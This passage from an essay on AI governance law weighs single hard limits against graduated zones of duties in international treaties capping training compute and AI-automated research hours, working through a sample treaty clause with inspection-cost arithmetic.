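Each tier or zone has an edge, and two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of it. If the drafters describe a zone in words such as "substantially automated", higher-order vagueness makes its edge as uncertain as the original line. Exact numbers remove that uncertainty, but they can still separate nearly identical models. For duties, this hardly matters once the steps are small. The objection is that the law should not treat similar models very differently. Few people would call a difference of €8,700 in audit costs very different treatment, and an objection to steps that small would apply equally to every tax bracket.

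A ban is different, because a developer is either allowed to train a model or not. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a developer planning a training run of 0.99 × 10^24 operations needs approval and must accept inspectors, while one planning a run of 1.01 × 10^24 may not carry it out at all. The monitored band restricts the first developer, but the second still loses everything it hoped to earn from the run. Accident law has the same sudden cutoff in states where injured people receive nothing once their share of the blame reaches half.

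Governments could smooth even this step by charging a fee that rose steeply with compute, but then the richest developers could pay to go past the danger point, which is unacceptable under a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe.

### When a steep step is better

Smooth duties are meant to follow harm, so they should rise steeply wherever harm does. In the earlier example of a 50-step cyberattack, protections would have to rise very steeply as a model's per-step accuracy rose from 90% to 99%.

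A legislature can put a sharp increase in obligations in the right place only if it knows where the harm begins. Suppose it thinks a sudden danger point lies somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, with every part of that range equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The expected harm then rises steadily across the range, even though the actual harm will arrive all at once, and this favours duties that rise steadily too. For a ban, the legislature still has to choose the point at which the expected harm of another run first exceeds its benefit. The ban will then forbid runs just past that point, even though they are only slightly worse for the world than no run.

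A single conspicuous line also helps people who must act on limited information. Kolber accepts that American police should be able to arrest someone without a warrant for a felony but not for most lesser crimes, because officers need a distinction they can apply on the spot. Rival governments have even less information about each other's data centres, so they need what Schelling called a focal point. Dividing the stakes among several steps helps less here, because an accusation of cheating damages trust between governments whether the step is worth €2 million or €250,000, and a treaty with eight steps creates eight possible grounds for accusation.

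Gradual rules may also be easier to weaken. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes slippery slopes on which people fail to resist a series of small changes because they pay too little attention to each one, not because one change persuades them to accept the next. Few people would notice if negotiators cut an audit formula by 5% every year, while lifting a ban would make headlines. But single limits can also erode, as when the United States raised its limit on computer exports five times in 30 months. How hard a limit is to amend probably matters more than whether it is the only one.

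### One treaty clause, written twice

Suppose negotiators want to limit automated AI research, measured as before by how many of every 10,000 research hours AI systems do. The simplest clause has one line:

*No party shall allow a developer to have AI systems do more than 5,000 of every 10,000 hours of its AI research.*

The alternative has three zones:

- *Up to 3,000 hours, the developer reports its total once a year.*
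- *From 3,000 to 7,000 hours, it also keeps a log and admits foreign inspectors for one day a year for every 20 hours above 3,000.*
- *No party shall allow more than 7,000 hours.*

Suppose a company's main research model clearly does 4,900 hours of work. For another 300 hours, the model proposes experiments and a member of staff approves each one. The company counts those 300 hours as human work and gets a total of 4,900 hours of AI work, while inspectors count them as AI work and get 5,200.

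Under the single line, the company is either within the law or in breach of a treaty. If each automated hour is worth €12,000 to it, as in the earlier example of an uncertain limit, cutting 200 hours would cost it €2.4 million. Its government would also have to decide whether to defend it. Under the three zones, the company has to admit inspectors for either 95 or 110 days a year. If each day costs it €2,000, the dispute is over €30,000, an eightieth as much, and neither government needs to get involved.

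At the bottom of the middle zone, the same disagreement is just as minor, because it only decides whether a company with 2,900 or 3,200 hours must start a log and admit inspectors for at most ten days. At the top, it is as serious as ever, because it again decides whether a company with 6,900 or 7,200 hours is in breach, with €2.4 million at stake.

The zones help the first company mainly because they move the ban from 5,000 hours to 7,000. If automated research becomes dangerous at 6,000, the second clause allows dangerous research that the first would ban. To stay safe, negotiators could keep the ban at 5,000 and put the monitored band between 3,000 and 5,000, but then the company gets the same verdict as under the single line.

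The band would still be useful, fairness aside, because the company would probably know how to count approvals by the time it reached 5,000 hours. Inspectors would have been visiting since it passed 3,000, and would probably have had to settle the method when only a few days of their time depended on the answer. This works only if the company spends some time in the band, and a single new model might take it from 2,500 hours to 6,000 in a month.
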